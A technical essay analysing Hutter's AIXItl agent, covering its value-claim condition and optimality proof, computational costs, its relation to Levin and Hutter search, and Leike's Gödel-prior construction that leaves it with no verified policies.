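The condition is that a program never claims more than its next reward plus its next claim, in expectation. Let $h$ be the history before cycle $k$, and let $a$ be the action that $p$ proposes after it. Then for every cycle and every history:

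$$w^p_k(h)\;\le\;\sum_{x}\Big[\,r(x)\,\xi(hax)\;+\;w^p_{k+1}(hax)\,\Big]$$

The sum is over the percepts $x$ that could follow, $r(x)$ is the reward in $x$, and $\xi(hax)$ is the total weight of the environment programs that fit the history extended by $a$ and $x$. After the last cycle $m$, the claim is 0. In the farm example, A violates the condition in cycle 1 because its claim is 10, but its next reward and next claim are both 0.

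This formula weights the rewards but not the next claims, because the claims already include the weights of the environment programs they are based on. Suppose $p$ has found two environment programs, each with a weight of 1/8, and would earn 4 at the end in either of them. It claims 4/8 + 4/8 = 1. The next percept carries no reward and is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Either percept rules out one program, so $p$ then claims 4/8 = 0.5. The two possible next claims add up to 1, so the condition holds. Averaging them would give 0.5 and wrongly make the original claim of 1 look too high.

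AIXItl cannot remember an old claim and require the program to meet it. With the same numbers, a claim of 1 could also have come from a policy that earns 8 after one percept and nothing after the other. Once the percept has arrived, the old claim does not determine how much reward is left.

Let $W_k(h)$ be the highest claim in the vote, and let $V^*_k(h)$ be AIXItl's own ξ-value, which accounts for every switch it will make. The proof works backwards from the last cycle to show that $V^*_k(h)\ge W_k(h)$ for every cycle $k$ and history $h$.

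After cycle $m$, both are 0. Now suppose the inequality holds in cycle $k+1$ after every history. In cycle $k$, some program $p$ wins the vote, and AIXItl performs its action $a$. If an environment program that stops responding counts as paying nothing from then on, then:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^*_k(h) \;&=\; \sum_x \Big[\,r(x)\,\xi(hax) + V^*_{k+1}(hax)\,\Big]\\
&\ge\; \sum_x \Big[\,r(x)\,\xi(hax) + W_{k+1}(hax)\,\Big]\\
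&\ge\; \sum_x \Big[\,r(x)\,\xi(hax) + w^p_{k+1}(hax)\,\Big]\\
&\ge\; w^p_k(h) \;=\; W_k(h)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits AIXItl's ξ-value into the next reward and everything after it. The second line uses the assumption about cycle $k+1$. The third holds because no program's claimed value is higher than that of the winner of the next vote, and the fourth is the condition on $p$. So the inequality holds in cycle $k$ too, and repeating the step extends it back to cycle 1.

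Under this condition, AIXItl satisfies VA, and the theorem guarantees that AIXItl's ξ-value is at least as high as the value claimed by any verified program that keeps to the time bound. AIXItl's ξ-value can still be lower than such a program's ξ-value, because a program's claimed value may be much lower than its ξ-value.

The proof would also work under a weaker condition, that the winning claim is at most the expected next reward plus the highest next claim by *any* program in the vote. The farm with the extra program meets this condition, because another program claims the harvest when A's own claim drops to 0.

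The same argument, applied to a single program, shows that any program meeting the condition also satisfies VA. AIXItl could therefore search for proofs of the condition instead. Many useful programs would pass, such as one that follows a fixed policy and computes its claim as a running sum over environment programs. Such a program only has to store each environment program it has counted and keep it in the sum until a percept rules it out. As with VA, the timer has to be part of the program before the proof search, because a program that runs out of time in the next cycle has a claim of 0 in that cycle.

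The condition alone would not make the agent harvest. If the setup phase rejects A and finds no better program, B wins both votes. The agent waits, sells the field and earns 1, as before, but now it has claimed only 1.

### Good policies that cannot justify their actions

Hutter lists several limits of the theorem. The most restrictive is that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their outputs with high claims. A program might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to establish how good they are.

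A neural network trained to keep a four-legged robot walking is a likely example. If it fits the bounds on length and time, it can enter the vote by claiming a running sum. But to raise that sum, it would have to find environment programs that reproduce every sensor reading so far, within its $t$ steps per cycle. It will find almost none, so its claim will be close to 0. Any program that can justify a slightly higher claim will beat it, including one that makes the robot fall over. The theorem still holds, because AIXItl has claimed at least as much as the network.

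Training often produces a second network that estimates future reward, perhaps quite accurately. But VA requires that the estimate never exceed a bound, and nobody knows how to prove this for a large network, especially when the bound is an average over all computable environments.

Hutter replies that, above a certain level of complexity, he does not expect policies to produce good actions without some process of justification. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a reasonable estimate of the ξ-value in a reasonable time. The concession seems to matter more than the reply. A chess program has a justification for its move, because it has searched ahead and scored the resulting positions. But the scores come from rules of thumb about the board, and no simple calculation converts them into a lower bound on reward across all environments that fit the history.

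Elsewhere in the chapter, Hutter compares AIXItl with a person who thinks of several possible reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and chooses the best. He considers AIXItl's outputs no worse than a person's, and thinks it is inferior only in needing more computing time, because it searches blindly for rigorous proofs. His claim about quality cannot hold in general when the bounds are fixed, because a person can act on a good estimate without a proof, while AIXItl may have to pass over the same action for a worse one that is easier to justify.

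### Continuing another program's strategy

AIXItl runs every program on a history that other programs helped to create. Hutter worries that a program may steer the environment into situations that suit only itself, so that no other program can take over successfully. In chess, his example, it is usually very hard to continue a game that someone else has begun, but a better player can easily take over for the next one.

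He therefore expects "probably no problem" if the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games, and perhaps none if its parts are only loosely connected. Within an episode, he expects the program in charge to stay in charge, because the others can make little use of its position. The farm example shows that this also depends on whether the program in charge keeps making high claims. B is a poor farmer, but it takes over mid-season because A claims nothing.

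The difficulty is worse for programs that can justify their actions only late. Imagine a chess program that steers every game towards a type of endgame it has completely worked out. It can make a high claim in those endgames but not in the opening, because it has no bound on what will happen in between. Other programs therefore choose the first thirty moves, and the game never reaches such an endgame, although the specialist might have won if it had played from the start. Theorem 14 does not rule this out, since it compares claims after the same history, and after the actual history the specialist can claim little.

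### Valid programs without a short proof

Hutter also notes that VA($p$) may be true but have no proof, or only proofs longer than $l_P$. He does not address this limitation further.

This could exclude the policy program in Hutter's π example, which runs a fast program for the digits but claims the weight of a shorter, slower one. Step 1 will not admit the policy program, however well it acts, unless there is a short enough proof that the fast and slow programs are equivalent. A version that claims only the weight of the fast program could pass. But if the fast program is 100 bits longer, this claim is about $10^{30}$ times smaller and would probably lose the vote.

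Increasing $l_P$ lets AIXItl include programs whose proofs of VA($p$) were too long for the smaller bound. If VA($p$) is true but has no proof in the chosen formal system, AIXItl excludes $p$ however large $l_P$ is.

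## How much computation would AIXItl need?

AIXItl would need more computation than the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, unless its policy programs and proofs were only a few dozen characters long. By Theorem 14, AIXItl's own program has length $O(\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P))$, the setup phase takes $O(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P})$ steps, and each cycle takes $O(2^l\cdot t)$ steps.

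O notation leaves out constant factors, however large. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, warns that this can mislead badly, because even $10^{42}$ counts as $O(1)$. The numerical examples below set all these constants to 1, so the true amount of computation would probably be higher.

### The length of AIXItl's own program

The nine steps of the algorithm are the same for all values of $l$, $t$ and $l_P$, so most of AIXItl's program is fixed text containing the axioms, a proof checker and a simulator for policy programs. Only the three numbers vary. A number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, so doubling it adds one digit. For $l=1{,}000$, $t=10^6$ and $l_P=10{,}000$, the numbers take 10, 20 and 14 digits, or 44 bits in total.

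So AIXItl is easy to write down, and a programmer could probably do it in a few pages. The other two requirements arise when a computer runs the program.

### The cost of the setup phase

The setup phase tests each of the $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits to see whether it is a proof, which gives the factor $2^{l_P}$. The other factor, $l_P^2$, is the time needed to check one string.

Hutter explains in the 2002 paper why checking a proof takes time proportional to the square of its length. The checker first compares each formula $F_i$ in a proof $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_n$ with the axioms. The number of axioms or axiom patterns is fixed, so this takes time proportional to the length of $F_i$. If $F_i$ is not an axiom, it must follow from earlier formulas. With suitable axioms, the only rule needed is modus ponens, which derives $F_i$ from two earlier formulas, $F_k$ and "$F_k$ implies $F_i$". The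 checker searches the earlier part of the proof for such a pair, which takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The number of formulas is also at most proportional to that length, which gives the square.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which presents a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the change is useful, gives a lower figure for the setup phase, $O(L\cdot 2^L)$, where $L$ is the maximum proof length. Hutter had used the same figure until his December 2000 paper, where he replaced the factor $L$ with $L^2$. The checking argument supports $L^2$. A faster checker might come close to Schmidhuber's figure if each line of a proof named the earlier lines it relied on and the computer could jump straight to them, but neither author describes such a checker.

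The difference is small compared with the exponential factor. At a proof length of 200 bits, the square makes the setup phase 200 times longer, but adding eight bits to the proof length would lengthen it more. The authors agree on the main point, and Schmidhuber writes that AIXItl does almost all of its work in the setup phase.

### The cost of a cycle

The figure of $2^l\cdot t$ comes from running about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each. Finding the highest claim adds little computation, because a program that runs for $t$ steps cannot write a claim longer than $t$ symbols. Hutter assumes that one Turing machine can simulate another with only a constant-factor slowdown. Without that assumption, the figure would have to be multiplied by a further factor for the simulation.

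This is a worst case because AIXItl runs only the verified programs. Most strings of $l$ bits are not working policy programs, and many of those that work overstate their value or have no proof of VA that is short enough. A program may also finish in far fewer than $t$ steps.

But the number of verified programs still grows exponentially with $l$ if $l_P$ is large enough. For example, a program that always claims 0 and pulls the left lever satisfies VA, and the proof is easy. Adding any string of bits after the last instruction, where the computer never reads it, gives a different program with the same behaviour and nearly the same proof. If the working part takes 100 bits and $l$ is 1,000, there are $2^{900}$ ways to fill the rest, or about $10^{271}$. None of AIXItl's steps removes duplicates, so it would run all these useless programs and collect their answers in every cycle, although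 each program would answer quickly.

### Memory

Theorem 14 does not include a figure for memory. Policy programs continue their earlier computations in each cycle, so AIXItl has to keep the work tape of every verified program, including those that have never won a vote. A program can write on at most one new cell of its work tape per step, which makes $t$ cells per cycle and $k\cdot t$ cells after $k$ cycles. In the worst case, all the tapes together take up

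$$2^l\cdot k\cdot t$$

cells. For $l=20$ and $t=10^6$, this is about $10^{15}$ cells after 1,000 cycles, or about 130 terabytes if each cell holds one bit.

The agent could save most of this memory by storing only the history and rerunning each program from the beginning in every cycle. It would then need work space for only one program at a time. But in cycle 1,000, each program would repeat 999 cycles of earlier computation, so the cycle would take 1,000 times as long.

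Keeping the tapes can also take time, depending on the computer. A computer with random-access memory can go straight to each program's stored state, but a Turing machine that stored all the work tapes end to end on a single tape would have to move past them one by one. The tapes can get longer with every cycle, so the time per cycle could also grow, and the bound of $2^l\cdot t$ would no longer hold.

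### The costs in numbers

The fastest supercomputer in the June 2026 list by TOP500 (2026) is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which performs $2.198\times10^{18}$ floating-point operations per second on the list's standard test. The table counts each step of AIXItl as one such operation. This equivalence is rough, but even an error of a factor of a million would not change the conclusions.

| Computation | Steps | Time on LineShine |
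|---|---|---|
| One cycle, $l=20$, $t=10^6$ | $10^{12}$ | half a microsecond |
| Setup phase, $l_P=200$ | $6\times10^{64}$ | $9\times10^{38}$ years |
| One cycle, $l=1{,}000$, $t=10^6$ | $10^{307}$ | $10^{281}$ years |
| Setup phase, $l_P=10{,}000$ | $2\times10^{3018}$ | $3\times10^{2992}$ years |

An ordinary computer could finish the computation in the first row in a few minutes, but a 20-bit limit on program length allows only about a million programs, all of them tiny.

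The setup phase in the second row is already infeasible, although 200 bits would hardly hold a useful proof. They hold only 25 characters of ordinary text, while a proof of VA($p$) has to contain the text of $p$ and reason about how it runs. Even all 500 machines on the November list together would need about $10^{38}$ years. Their combined speed is 19.57 exaflop/s, or $1.957\times10^{19}$ operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). In one year, LineShine alone could search all proofs of up to 73 bits, or about nine characters.

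Physics also limits how much computation is possible. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations on $10^{90}$ bits since the Big Bang. He calculated the limit on operations from the universe's density and age, using a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits a system's operations per second in proportion to its energy. If gravity can also store information, the limit on memory rises to about $10^{120}$ bits, though Lloyd treats this figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity.

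A single cycle with $l=1{,}000$ and $t=10^6$ would take all the operations of $10^{187}$ universes, each capable of $10^{120}$. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, which is short for a program meant to act intelligently. With $10^{120}$ operations, AIXItl could complete one cycle at the same $t$ for programs of at most 378 bits, or a setup phase for proofs of at most 381 bits, both about 47 characters. Memory is an even tighter constraint, because $10^{90}$ bits could hold all programs only up to about 290 bits long, with no room for their work tapes.

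### Why the setup phase costs more than running the agent

In the abstract of his chapter, Hutter says AIXItl's computation time is of order $t\cdot2^l$. This is the time for one cycle and excludes the setup phase. Later in the chapter, he admits that setup takes much longer than $k$ cycles for any reasonable $k$, and that the practical significance of his time bound is therefore "somewhat limited".

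The reason is the length of the proofs. Hutter expects a proof of VA($p$) to be much longer than $p$ itself. Each additional bit doubles the number of strings to check, so the setup phase costs as much as

$$k \;\approx\; \frac{l_P^2}{t}\cdot 2^{\,l_P-l}$$

cycles. Suppose a proof needed only 100 bits more than its program, which is surely too few. With $l=1{,}000$ and $t=10^6$, the setup phase would then cost as much as $10^{30}$ cycles. If the proof were ten times as long as the program, it would cost as much as $10^{2711}$ cycles.

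Formally, the total computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cycles, because the setup phase takes a fixed amount of time that becomes negligible after enough cycles, but no agent could run for that many.

Hutter thinks the factor $2^l$ limits a direct implementation to toy environments at best. He is a little more hopeful in the December paper, where he points out that Levin search has the same large factor and that researchers have still applied it successfully to a variety of problems. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, until one produces a solution that the computer can check. The comparison is fair for the computation per cycle, which the example with $l=20$ shows is manageable. But Levin search tests each proposed solution directly, without first searching for proofs, so its successes are little evidence that anyone could run AIXItl's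 setup phase.

Checking an existing proof of a million bits takes only about $10^{12}$ steps, as many as one cycle with $l=20$. A programmer could therefore write a few policy programs with proofs of VA, check the proofs, and start the agent at step 4 of the algorithm. The agent would then choose only among these programs, and Theorem 14 would no longer cover every program within the bounds.

### What a longer setup phase could buy

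Hutter uses the earlier task of decrypting a message encrypted with RSA to distinguish how many cycles an agent needs to learn a task from how much computing time it needs. A short program can decrypt the message by first finding the prime factors of the public number $n$, but it is extremely slow. AIXI has little to learn because the program is short and its running time does not matter to AIXI. In AIXItl, a policy program has only $t$ steps per cycle, far too few to factor a large $n$.

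Hutter concedes that no practical setup time would be enough to find the factors. Even in theory, his suggestion that the setup phase could find them once and for all needs a qualification, because this phase ends before the agent receives $n$. The agent therefore has to keep programs with all possible factors, and each program tests its own number when $n$ arrives.

In effect, AIXItl factors $n$ by trying every candidate. A typical $n$ has 2,048 bits and two prime factors of 1,024 bits each. A program needs to contain only one factor, since dividing $n$ by it gives the other, but $l$ must still be greater than 1,024. There are about $10^{308}$ numbers of up to 1,024 bits, so the agent may have to run about that many programs in every cycle. Each program stays within its $t$ steps, but together they take at least as much computation as trying all these numbers as divisors of $n$. The setup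 phase takes even more computation, because the proof for each program has to include the number that the program contains.

A policy program could also factor $n$ without relying on the setup phase, by continuing the calculation from one cycle to the next. If the calculation takes a billion times $t$ steps, the program cannot decrypt messages until a billion cycles have passed.

A longer setup phase is more useful when a policy program depends on a fact that holds for every history. In Hutter's π example, the fact is that a fast program and a slow one produce the same digits. The proof may be far too long for any program to find in $t$ steps, but the setup phase has to find it only once. The policy program can then use the fast version in every cycle.

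## How is AIXItl related to Hutter's fastest algorithm?

Hutter search, which Hutter calls the fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems, grew out of AIXItl. Both search formal proofs for programs that meet a certain condition. AIXItl uses these programs to choose actions, while Hutter search uses them to compute a given function as fast as possible. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) described the first version of Hutter search in December 2000, eight months after AIXItl, and named AIXItl as a precursor. Hutter search also builds on Levin search, a much older method.

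### Levin search

In a two-page 1973 paper, Leonid Levin stated that a single method is optimal, up to a constant factor, for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the prime factors of a large number is such a problem, because a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, and stops at the first output that passes the check. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber writes only that this "may be" the algorithm Levin had in mind.

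If $p$ takes $T$ steps to find a solution and check it, Levin search takes at most

$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot T$$

steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including those that nobody has discovered. The factor is also the same for every input, so it does not grow with the size of the number to be factored. But it is large. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, point out that a program of 50 bits already means a factor of about $10^{15}$, and few useful programs are that short.

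No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so the search proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, the computer runs every program of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Levin describes the same order in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022). He ranks candidates by program length plus the binary logarithm of running time, including the time for the check. He stresses that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors "completely". In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (2010), Trevisan studied whether the dependence on program length could be polynomial instead of exponential.

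Levin search needs a quick way to check a program's output, because that output can be anything. This requirement rules out problems such as multiplying two matrices, where Hutter knew of no way to check a product faster than computing it. It also rules out choosing an action, since checking that an action is best would mean comparing uncomputable ξ-values.

### Hutter search

Hutter search replaces the check of each answer with a proof about the program. It starts from an input $x$ and a program $p^*$ that computes the desired function, or a formal definition of the function if no program is known. It then searches for programs $p$ that provably compute the same function for every input and provably finish within a time bound. Another program, $t_p$, computes this bound from $x$ as a number of steps.

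Three processes run side by side:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing time and goes through all proofs in order of length. When a proof shows that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ within the bound $t_p$, A adds the pair to a list.
- Process B gets another 10 per cent and evaluates the listed bounds for the input $x$. It runs them in parallel, as in Levin search, with a share of $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t_p)}$ for each pair, and records the program with the lowest bound so far.
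- Process C gets the remaining 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. It starts with $p^*$ and switches to a better program at the start of the next run. When a program finishes, C outputs its answer and stops all three processes.

Hutter proved that, for every program $p$ with such a proof, the whole search takes at most

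$$5\cdot t_p(x)\;+\;d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)\;+\;c_p$$

steps. The middle term contains $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$, the time needed to evaluate the bound. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$. For large inputs the first term usually dominates, because most bounds are far quicker to evaluate than the program is to run. Hutter search is then at most about five times slower than the best provable time bound, and nobody has to know the program or the proof in advance.

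### Where the 5 and the constants come from

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling runs. Suppose B has already found a program that needs 512 steps. Process C requires a program to halt in fewer steps than the run allows, so the run of 512 steps fails and the run of 1,024 succeeds. The runs allow $1+2+4+\dots+1{,}024=2{,}047$ steps in total, almost four times 512. Since C gets only 80 per cent of the time, the total across all processes is 2,559 steps, just under five times 512. This is the worst case, and it counts the last run in full even though the program stops halfway through.

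In the 2002 paper, Hutter reduced the factor of 5 only to slightly more than 4, by giving C a larger share of the time. Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter told him the same year how to get it below $1+\epsilon$ for any positive $\epsilon$. One way to do this is to drop the doubling runs. C keeps running its current program and switches only if another program's bound is lower than the number of steps the current one may still need. Once $p$ is available, that number is at most $t_p(x)$. It falls by one with every step, and a switch can only lower it further, so C finishes within $t_p(x)$ more steps. The remaining slowdown comes from the time given to A and B, but reducing their share makes $c_p$ and $d_p$ larger.

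For the original version, the two constants are:

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\big)$$

The factor $2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1}$ in $c_p$ is an upper limit on the number of strings that A tests before it reaches the right proof, and the squared factor is the time to check one string. The power of 2 in $d_p$ comes from the small share of time that B gives to each bound. Both constants contain the factor 40, which is 10 times 4. The 10 comes from running A and B at a tenth of full speed. The 4 comes from C, which may be partway through a long run when the better program arrives, and this can delay the answer by that further factor.

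If the program and its bound total 100 bits, $d_p$ is about $5\times10^{31}$. A bound that takes 100 steps to evaluate then adds $5\times10^{33}$ steps, which would take about 70 million years on LineShine. If the proof has 1,000 bits and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$.

### Multiplying matrices

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices in $n^2(2n-1)$ steps, slightly less than $2n^3$. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes about $c\cdot n^{2.81}$ steps for some constant $c$. Given only the standard method as $p^*$, Hutter search would eventually find Strassen's and take at most $5c\cdot n^{2.81}$ steps plus the two smaller terms. Hutter did not know whether a method with $d\cdot n^2\log n$ steps exists, but if one does and has the necessary proofs, Hutter search already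 achieves $5d\cdot n^2\log n$ for large enough matrices.

But "large enough" means far larger than any matrix used in practice. For $n=1{,}000$, the standard method takes about $2\times10^9$ steps. Process C starts running it at once and finishes within about $10^{10}$ steps of total time. By then, A has run for about $10^9$ steps, enough to test all strings of up to about 20 bits, and no proof about matrices is that short. So Hutter search returns the output of the standard method, after up to five times as long as the standard method alone would take. If the proof for a better method has 1,000 bits, the standard method would need $10^{309}$ steps only once the matrices had about $10^{103}$ rows.

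Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and suggests replacing the blind enumeration with better theorem provers. More speculatively, he suggests special proof formats that a computer can check exponentially faster, and expects them to reduce both constants to their logarithms. It is hard to see how, because faster checking does not reduce the number of strings to check. Still, his theorem does not show that such constants are unavoidable, since, as *The program is still there* (2026) notes, it gives an upper bound for one algorithm rather than a lower bound for all of them.

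### How a fastest algorithm is possible at all

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem seems to rule out Hutter's result, because it shows that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is much faster, even exponentially faster, on all but finitely many inputs.

Hutter's theorem avoids the conflict because it compares Hutter search only with programs that provably compute the same function. Suppose the search computes one of Blum's functions, and a program $q$ computes the same function exponentially faster. If the formal system could prove that $q$ computes this function, process A would find the proof, and the step count of $q$ could serve as its own time bound. Hutter search would then be slower than $q$ by at most a factor of $d_q+5$ plus a constant, which contradicts the exponential gap. So these faster programs exist, but the formal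 system cannot prove that they compute the function.

The algorithm can also handle programs with no quickly computable time bound by using a program's own step count as its bound. Hutter's example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With this bound, the huge constant $d_p$ multiplies the whole running time, as the factor $2^l$ does in AIXItl. Hutter calls AIXItl a precursor specifically for this case.

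Hutter search itself has no proof of equivalence to $p^*$, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Its answers are correct only if the formal system never proves a false equivalence, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove this about itself.

Hutter also showed that if Hutter search starts from the shortest program provably equivalent to $p^*$, the combined program is only a fixed number of bits longer than that shortest program, and the same kind of time bound applies. A short program therefore doesn't have to be slow on large inputs, and using a longer one can reduce the running time by at most a constant factor and the two smaller terms.

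### The two constructions side by side

| | AIXItl | Hutter search |
|---|---|---|
| Task | choose an action in each cycle | compute a given function |
| What the proof shows | the program never claims more than its ξ-value | the program computes the function within a time bound |
| Number that ranks programs | claimed value (highest wins) | time bound (lowest wins) |
| Limits fixed in advance | program length, steps per cycle, proof length | none |
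| Proof search | before the first cycle | during the computation |
| Programs it runs | all verified programs, in every cycle | mainly the one with the lowest bound |
| Large constants | $2^l$ multiplies the time of every cycle, and the setup phase comes on top | $c_p$ is an added term, and $d_p$ multiplies only the time to evaluate the bound |

Hutter search can concentrate on one program because all the programs on its list give the same output and differ only in speed. AIXItl's verified programs output different actions, so the agent has to run them all to compare their value estimates.

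### Can Hutter search remove the factor $2^l$?

Hutter has remarked that Hutter search can avoid the factor $2^l$ in AIXItl, but with an even larger additive constant. In this approach, $p^*$ is AIXItl itself, with fixed values of $l$, $t$ and $l_P$. Hutter search then has to compute AIXItl as a function from the percepts so far to the next action. It does not need the past actions as input because they follow from the percepts.

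The 2002 paper extends Hutter search to agents, which receive their input one percept at a time. Process A continues its proof search from one cycle to the next, so $c_p$ adds to the running time only once. Process C stores all earlier inputs and outputs and can replay them whenever it switches to a new program.

If some program $p$ provably chooses the same actions as AIXItl and needs far fewer than $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, Hutter search will eventually run nearly as fast as $p$. This removes the factor $2^l$, except for any part of it that remains in the running time of $p$. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a program exists. If AIXItl is already the fastest program that provably computes its own actions, the factor stays, and Hutter search brings no speedup and can make each decision up to five times slower.

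Removing AIXItl's duplicate policy programs, which differ only in unread bits, would probably let it choose the same actions with much less work, and the equivalence should be fairly easy to prove. It would still need the setup phase and still run every program that behaves differently from the rest.

For a finite lifetime, a table of AIXItl's actions is a much faster program. With two possible percepts per cycle and a lifetime of ten cycles, an action can follow 1,023 percept histories, so for two possible actions the table takes only 1,023 bits. Looking up an action takes almost no time. But the obvious proof that the table is correct follows AIXItl's computation step by step, so it is at least as long as the computation. For $l=1{,}000$ and $t=10^6$, a single cycle can take $10^{307}$ steps, so $c_p$ would be at least $2^{10^{307}}$. A shorter proof may exist, but it would have to show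 in some other way that no verified program ever outputs a higher claim than the one whose action is in the table.

Even a successful speed-up would leave the agent's choices unchanged. In the earlier farm example, it would still sow and then sell the field, but it would reach those decisions faster. Hutter search also can't start from the formula for AIXI instead of from AIXItl. No program computes AIXI's actions for every lifetime, so the search would have nothing to find.

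### A variation without the additive constant?

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, combined the two searches into a simpler algorithm and claimed that its running time has no additive constant. The algorithm works in rounds, with a budget of $T$ steps that doubles each round. In each round, it writes down the first $T\cdot2^{-\ell(f)}$ characters of every proof $f$ of up to $\log_2 T$ bits. If the last formula states an equivalence and a time bound, the algorithm evaluates the bound within a limited number of steps. At the end of the round, it spends $T$ steps running the program with the lowest bound. Chedid claimed a running time of $O(\ell(f)^2)\cdot t_p(x)$, where $p$ is the program that gives the answer and $f$ is its proof.

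His derivation assumes that the algorithm stops in a round whose budget is at most $t_p(x)$, which is impossible for short computations. Suppose the shortest usable proof has 1,000 bits and the program it identifies needs 1,000 steps. With the hidden constant set to 1, the claimed running time is $10^9$ steps. But the algorithm needs a budget of about $10^{304}$ to write out all 1,000 bits of the proof. Unlike Hutter's process C, it does not run $p^*$ in the meantime, so it cannot answer earlier.

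The claim is plausible only when $t_p(x)$ is greater than about $2^{\ell(f)}$, an unstated condition on the inputs that replaces the large additive constant. For such inputs, Hutter's constant $c_p$ is also at most about $80\cdot O(\ell(f)^2)$ times $t_p(x)$, so his bound already gives much the same result for this term. As inputs grow further, the factor in Hutter's bound falls towards 5, while Chedid's stays at about $\ell(f)^2$, or a million for a 1,000-bit proof.

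### Practical universal search

Schaul and Schmidhuber made Levin search usable by giving up some of its generality. The search's slowdown depends on the length of a program's code, and the user chooses the coding language. Their method leaves the search unchanged but gives very short codes to programs that experts expect to work well in a given field, and it can leave out all others. A broader language covers more problems but makes the codes longer and the slowdown greater.

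They tested the method on satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. Their language contained two existing solvers. G2WSAT, a randomised local search, quickly finds an assignment if there is one, but never stops if there is none. Satz-Rand handles both cases but is much slower. The code 11 stood for Satz-Rand, while 01, 001, 0001 and so on stood for G2WSAT with a different random seed each time. Satz-Rand therefore got a third of the computing time, the first seed of G2WSAT got another third, and all its other seeds together got the rest.

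The test set had 100 formulas with 250 variables each, half of them unsatisfiable, and results were averaged over 20 runs. The combined search was never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers. This limit follows from the time shares, so the experiment could only confirm it. The extra seeds helped on formulas that were barely satisfiable, where a single run of G2WSAT may have an unlucky start.

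Running several seeds can even reduce the average time. Suppose a randomised solver takes one second in half of its runs and 1,000 seconds in the other half, for an average of about 500 seconds. If the first seed gets half of the computing time, the second a quarter, and so on, the average falls to about 12 seconds, because one of the first few seeds is usually fast.

Other researchers kept Levin's idea but set the time shares differently. The LevinTS algorithm, from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, guided by a policy that assigns a probability to each sequence. The higher the probability assigned to a successful sequence, the lower the guaranteed limit on the search time.

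The satisfiability test also went beyond Levin's original setting. A computer can quickly check an assignment from G2WSAT, but no comparably quick check is known for Satz-Rand's answer that a formula has no solution. The combined search relies on that answer because its designers knew that Satz-Rand is a complete solver. Their knowledge took the place of process A in Hutter search.

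## Can AIXItl end up with no policies to run?

AIXItl can end up with no policies to run if its universal Turing machine is built in a particular way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, describes a machine on which no policy program has a proof of VA, the condition that the value a program reports never exceeds its ξ-value. The setup phase then produces an empty list for all values of $l$, $t$ and $l_P$. Hutter's optimality theorem remains true on this machine, but only because it compares AIXItl with programs that have a proof of VA, and there are none.

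### What arithmetic cannot prove about itself

Leike assumes that AIXItl searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms describe 0, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Logicians can code programs and their computations as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program never halts" or VA($p$).

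A formal system is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation. The usual rules of logic then allow it to prove every statement, so its proofs are worthless. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

This limit also applies to a statement about a program. Let $c$ be a program that lists the theorems of PA one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. PA is consistent if and only if $c$ never halts. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that $c$ never halts.

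### The Gödel prior

Leike starts from an ordinary universal machine $U$ and builds a new one, $U'$. In cycle $k$, $U'$ first runs $c$ for $k$ steps. If $c$ has halted by then, $U'$ outputs a claimed value of 2, regardless of the policy program. Otherwise, it runs the policy program just as $U$ would.

A claim of 2 is impossibly high because Leike scales rewards so that no policy can have a value above 1. Hutter does not divide the sum of rewards, so to make an impossibly high claim under his definition, the machine would have to output a number greater than the lifetime $m$ times the largest possible reward.

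Since $c$ never halts, $U'$ never outputs this claim. Every program has the same output on both machines and merely takes a little longer on $U'$. Yet PA cannot prove VA($p$) for any program $p$ on $U'$:

1. Suppose $c$ halted after $s$ steps. From cycle $s$ onwards, every policy program on $U'$ would claim 2, so VA($p$) would be false for every $p$. This argument is simple enough for PA, which therefore proves that if $c$ halts, no program satisfies VA.
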